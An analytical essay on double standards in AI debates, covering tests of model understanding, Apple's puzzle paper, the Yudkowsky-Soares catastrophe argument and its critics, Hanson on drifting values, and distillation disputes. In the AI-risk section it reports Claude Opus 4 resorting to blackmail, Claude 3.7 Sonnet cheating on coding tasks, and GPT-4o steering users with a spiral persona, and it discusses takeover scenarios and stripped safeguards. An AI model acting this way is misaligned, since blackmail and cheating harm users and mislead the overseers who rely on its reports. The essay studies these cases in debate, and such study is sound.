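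These rates are high for anyone who can recite the definition. It is less clear whether they are higher than people's, because no group of people took the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but some pupils can recite definitions they can't use. The framework also treats every wrong answer after a correct definition as a misunderstanding, though some of a person's wrong answers would be slips. The team did address the concern that giving one definition is too easy a test of understanding. They looked only at concepts where a model had also classified several examples correctly, and found that its success on further examples rose only modestly.

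Other evidence supports the idea that models can succeed and fail in ways that people don't. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which an earlier model, BERT, came close to human scores. Other researchers found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict which option was correct. When they removed these clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. People also misread unlikely sentences, though the difference is probably smaller.

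The difference that justifies separate tests is real, at least for these models, and it is relevant to the purpose of an exam. It justifies asking a model more questions, and stranger ones, before crediting it with a concept, but it doesn't justify a higher standard of understanding. The standard can remain the ability to use the concept correctly in new cases, while the questions are chosen to detect the ways each kind of candidate might answer correctly without understanding. A person who had memorised past papers should get extra questions for the same reason.

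If a model's misunderstandings aren't like human ones, its failures are as hard to interpret as its successes, a consequence of the argument that critics of language models may like less. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do much else with words, but we can't infer the same about a model. Anyone who dismisses a model's exam results because it isn't human, but treats one childish mistake as decisive, is relying on the difference between models and people only when it helps their case.

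### Apple's puzzles

All these questions came up in a 2025 dispute over a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles to test models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg, then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

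The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to complete. The models had to write out every move, and the paper gives an output limit for only two of them, Claude and DeepSeek, of 64,000 tokens. Even at five tokens a move, a solution for fifteen disks would need more than 160,000. In a second puzzle, actors and their agents had to cross a river, with no actor allowed near someone else's agent unless their own was present. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so it would be a mistake to mark down either a model or a person for failing to solve it.

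Apple's team revised the paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. The collapse still began at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Most models failed the river puzzle at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Giving the models a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The objections to the dropped puzzles were right, but they didn't explain the main result.

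The paper also has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how people would have done. Few of us could dictate 255 moves without a slip. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who defended the paper, replied that we may expect machines to do things that people can't. That is a sensible standard for a tool. We would return a calculator that got long multiplication wrong, however badly we do it ourselves, and anyone who wants to trust a model with a long procedure should care if it makes a mistake at move 40. But the standard is too strict as a test of thinking, because people who fail at long multiplication still understand multiplication. Marcus's reply supports the conclusion that these models were unreliable, but concluding that they weren't reasoning would require evidence that people who can reason don't fail in the same way when working with pen and paper under the same rules.

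When critics asked why the models couldn't write a program to solve the puzzles, Apple's team compared themselves to a maths teacher who bans software from an exam to see whether the student understands. The comparison is partly fair, but Mancoridis and colleagues have shown why a rule that reveals understanding in students may not reveal it in models. The team also appealed to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent answers in Chinese by following a rule book. They took it to show that a model could use tools without understanding the problem. But Searle's argument applies to following rules of any kind, so it would equally discount a perfect list of moves written out without a program. On that argument, solving the puzzles could never be evidence that the models understand, even though failing them could be evidence that they don't.

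The models in this dispute are now old. If a newer one proves a difficult theorem, a critic who took a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that models can't reason should count the proof as evidence that they can, or explain why only failures are informative. The proof wouldn't settle whether the model understands mathematics as a mathematician does.

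## Charges of double standards over AI risk and developers' conduct

In the argument over whether AI will end in catastrophe, each side also accuses the other of choosing which behaviour counts, as a critic does by counting a model's failures but ignoring its successes.

### Evidence for catastrophe

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expect that a superintelligence trained by anything like present methods would have goals very unlike ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work as soon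 as possible, but that interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

They argue that a prediction about future AI deserves belief only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it, and that such a theory should make testable predictions about existing systems. This standard is strict but possible to meet, because they don't ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable.

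Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares haven't given enough evidence for their claims about AI risk. In the chapter on why AIs would turn out badly, the critics found about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no research on real models. An online appendix lists real incidents: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, and that most chatbots rarely show them.

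Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object, in what amounts to a charge of double standards, that we could explain away anyone's good behaviour like this. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

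The blackmail is more informative than the friendliness because developers were trying to prevent it. If a well-meaning model and a model that had only learned to sound polite would both be polite in 99 conversations out of 100, a polite conversation can't help us tell which one we have. But this justifies Yudkowsky and Soares in discounting only behaviour that training directly rewarded. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these models every day in situations that never came up in training, and good conduct there should count for something. Their cookie example is weaker. We trust the co-worker because we have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned us and didn't, and we have no such experience of AIs that could get away with harming us.

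In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point rebuttal, S.K. makes the related argument that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking now. If that is right, both sides should expect there to have been no attacks so far. S.K. instead looks for evidence in odd behavior that is harder to call a human failing, such as GPT-4o developing a persona that was obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit.

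The spirals are also a useful test of Barnett and colleagues' rival theory that the models have human drives. People blackmail, flatter and persecute one another, and are often kind, so this theory would fit almost anything a model did. To meet their own rule, its defenders would have to say what behaviour would count against it. They already set aside models' strange responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs.

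Some commenters on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought its demand for empirical evidence was unfair. One accused the essay of admitting only that kind of evidence, which is partly unfair because the essay has a section on theory. Another argued that the case for the worst dangers has to be logical, since they may not appear until AIs are very capable. But logical arguments also need evidence. An engineer can show on paper that a bridge will collapse, but the calculation uses measurements of steel. The case for catastrophe likewise depends on premises about training, and researchers can check some of those now.

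One such premise comes from evolution, which produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who like ice cream, though nobody could easily have predicted either. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model, adjusts every parameter. They think gradient descent is more like an upbringing, since a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that cultures have condemned extramarital sex without preventing it. A commenter on the repost adds that developers can adjust those parameters only through a simple scoring rule, so their control is much cruder than it sounds.

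Anyone who argues from evolution should let opponents argue from upbringing, or explain why evolution is the better comparison. Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent about which comparisons they allow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill us, and that the methods must then work the first time on AIs that can. They argue that slow progress wouldn't help, just as raising unfriendly dragons slowly wouldn't help. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this because dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer. But a few paragraphs earlier they had supported their own view with genetically engineered superhumans, who don't exist either. Their other comparisons are better. Cars and planes did become safer through trial and error, and Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but can't conquer the world.

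The same demand applies to their own forecasts. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that automating all work will probably make most people vastly better off, even if wages fall below subsistence. They expect governments to share the wealth, because public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They also point to Qatar, where citizens live well although migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce.

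These facts about real countries are better evidence than a dialogue between aliens, and "probably" needs less support than near-certainty. But the examples of social spending come from economies that still needed most people's labour, and the Qatar comparison assumes that AI workers will stay under control, which is the point in dispute. The essay doesn't say what would count against the forecast. It could have predicted, for instance, that social spending will rise fastest where AI replaces the most workers.

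The forecast that developers will keep AI safe by fixing problems as they arise is easier to test. Barnett and colleagues cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and if newer models turn out harder to control, that should count against the forecast. But if two forecasts differ only about what happens once AIs can overpower us, no earlier observation can favour either, and rejecting only one of them as unfalsifiable would be an isolated demand for rigor. They still differ in how they can be refuted, because a catastrophe would immediately refute a forecast of safety, but years without one can't refute a forecast of doom that gives no date.

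Two commenters on the repost tried to settle their differences with a bet. Someone who expects catastrophe can't collect after it happens, so the sceptic would pay $1,000 at the start. If the world was still going as usual at the end of 2034, the believer would repay $2,000, scaled up by the growth in global share prices. Ignoring the risk of default, the believer should accept if the chance that money will have stopped mattering by then is above 50%. But money could stop mattering because everyone is dead or because everyone is rich. The bet would therefore separate people who expect drastic change soon from people who don't, and Yudkowsky and Barnett would be on the same side.

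### Human and artificial descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI with alien values ask more of it than they ask of their own descendants. *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues from three premises: human culture is very plastic, it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, perhaps soon enough for some of us to meet them, and that they will be more powerful than we are.

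In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Hanson (2025) argues that their reasoning about AI applies equally to our descendants. If we can't predict what a mind will want after training or natural selection has shaped it, and most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us, then we should expect any descendants who change to kill us too. Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much. *AI is Acceleration*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, adds that descendants have always changed their values and eventually been able to win most conflicts with their ancestors, who made great sacrifices for them anyway.

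The rule in question is that we should not hand power to successors whose values differ greatly from ours. Whether AIs and grandchildren differ in a relevant way depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that AIs will murder us or seize our property from the fear that a future shaped by their values will contain almost nothing of worth. He adds that people like Yudkowsky don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, so they don't rely on that difference.

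Speed is a more serious candidate for a difference between AIs and human descendants. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase of three of Hanson's debates, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that people accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it adds up, but not a sudden takeover. If values could be measured this way and each generation kept 99% of what it inherited, about half of our values would remain after 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. If culture changed fifty times faster, as Hanson expects, the same loss would take about 35 years. Speed therefore separates AIs from human descendants only if Hanson is wrong about how fast human culture will change without AI.

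Speed matters a great deal to people who fear being killed, because the values of people in the year 4000 can't hurt anyone alive today. Hanson replies that clock time matters less than how many events the creatures involved experience, but that is little comfort to people whose own lives would still run at the old pace. For someone who cares only about whether the distant future is worth having, a worthless one is just as bad whether it arrives quickly or slowly, though a slower change leaves more time to correct it. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepts that human values may drift too, and suggests spending more than ten of the next billion years on the problem before giving up.

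The size of the change is harder to judge. According to Lantz, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks something about human beings has kept their cultures broadly acceptable. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who also disagrees with Hanson, suspects that AIs could have any values at all, whereas biology limits ours. Hanson answers that anthropology shows biology limits human values very little. He also expects AIs to inherit many of our values, because we train them on our culture and sell them to do human jobs. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that an AI that fits into the economy will care about what we care about. An employee, for example, can be excellent at a job and still want something quite different from the employer.

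A commenter on Overcoming Bias offered another difference. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can still improve an engine's design, while random changes will ruin it. The relevant question would then be whether someone who shares our values is guiding the change. This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but it doesn't separate AIs from people. Hanson holds that human values have changed mainly through competition and circumstance, with little help from reasoning. If he is right, nobody has been guiding those changes either.

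Hanson says that people who think AIs are much more dangerous than human descendants must also think those descendants are much less likely to kill earlier generations, and he asks how sure they are. Most of us are fairly sure, because the young have long been strong enough to kill the old and seldom do. Hanson expects laws and incentives to restrain AIs too, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still protect us if AIs held most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson, arguing that clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might not either, and a conspiracy among them would risk exposure each time it recruited a member. This is a good reason to doubt some takeover scenarios, though another commenter replies that it assumes many of the AIs are already trustworthy.

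Hanson accuses Mowshowitz of holding AIs to a much higher standard than grandchildren. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz agrees and defends being partial. But he adds that he would be upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. His position passes the swap test, so he and Hanson disagree about how different the two kinds of descendant will be.

Even if Hanson is right about that, it doesn't follow that we should relax about AI. Carlsmith notes that someone who learned that human values would drift into worthlessness could try to steer the human future too, without being inconsistent. Hanson objects that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't do this to us. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values, and that creatures who loved suffering would be glad too. A better question is whether the Greeks would be glad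 on reflection. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he doesn't think reasoning is what changed our values. Carlsmith still finds something troubling in the wish to control what future people care about, and thinks people who want to control the values of AIs should too.

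### Distillation and copyright

In the third dispute, the AI companies are accused of a double standard. The dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI has since told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around its access restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

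Critics reply that OpenAI and Anthropic built their own models from books, articles and websites without asking the people who wrote them. They argue that if nobody may train a model on other people's work without permission, the companies broke that rule first.

But Anthropic doesn't appeal to that rule. It calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects instead that the three companies broke its terms of service, evaded its regional restrictions and used false accounts.

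US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", depending partly on what the copier does with a work and whether this harms the market for it. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, because training turned the books into something very different. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to keep in a library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. The company later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered.

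Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria added that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a rival search tool. Other courts need not follow these trial-court decisions.

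Alsup separated what a company learns from a work from how it got the copy, and Anthropic draws much the same distinction in its complaint about false accounts. Anthropic could therefore hold, without special pleading, that anyone may train on material they obtained honestly. Under that rule, both the 24,000 accounts and the pirated library were wrong. One test of whether Anthropic really holds the rule is whether it would object to an AI company opening thousands of false accounts to copy a newspaper's archive, as anyone who objects to what happened to Claude should.

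The contract is also a real difference, but a narrower one. People who open an account with Anthropic agree to its terms, while a novelist whose book ends up in a training set has usually had no chance to set any. This shows that the distillers broke a promise, but not that the novelist had less right to be asked. If a website's terms forbid automated copying, a developer who copies it anyway can't rely on the difference. US copyright law favours the novelist, because it protects only works with a human author and so may not cover a chatbot's answers.

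Developers can also argue that they transform what they take. A model trained on novels can write code or explain a tax form, whereas a distilled model is meant to do the same work as the original, as Ross's search tool was. This is their best reason for treating the cases differently, but the difference is one of degree. A model trained on novels can also write novels, and Chhabria's point about flooded markets applies to those.

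Another argument against distillation is that the copy may lose the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a weapon. That would be a good reason to worry, but it doesn't depend on who owns the outputs. A developer who makes this argument should object just as strongly when a paying customer removes the safeguards, and less strongly when a distiller keeps them.

Nationality may affect how people judge the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) connects the accusation with growing American concern that Chinese firms are gaining an unfair advantage. If DeepSeek were a start-up in California, there would be no breach of the regional restrictions, but the false accounts and broken terms would remain, and Anthropic should complain about those in the same words.

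None of this excuses the distillers. Defending them by pointing to the pirated books would be a *tu quoque*, because the people who wrote those books have a grievance against Anthropic that DeepSeek doesn't share.
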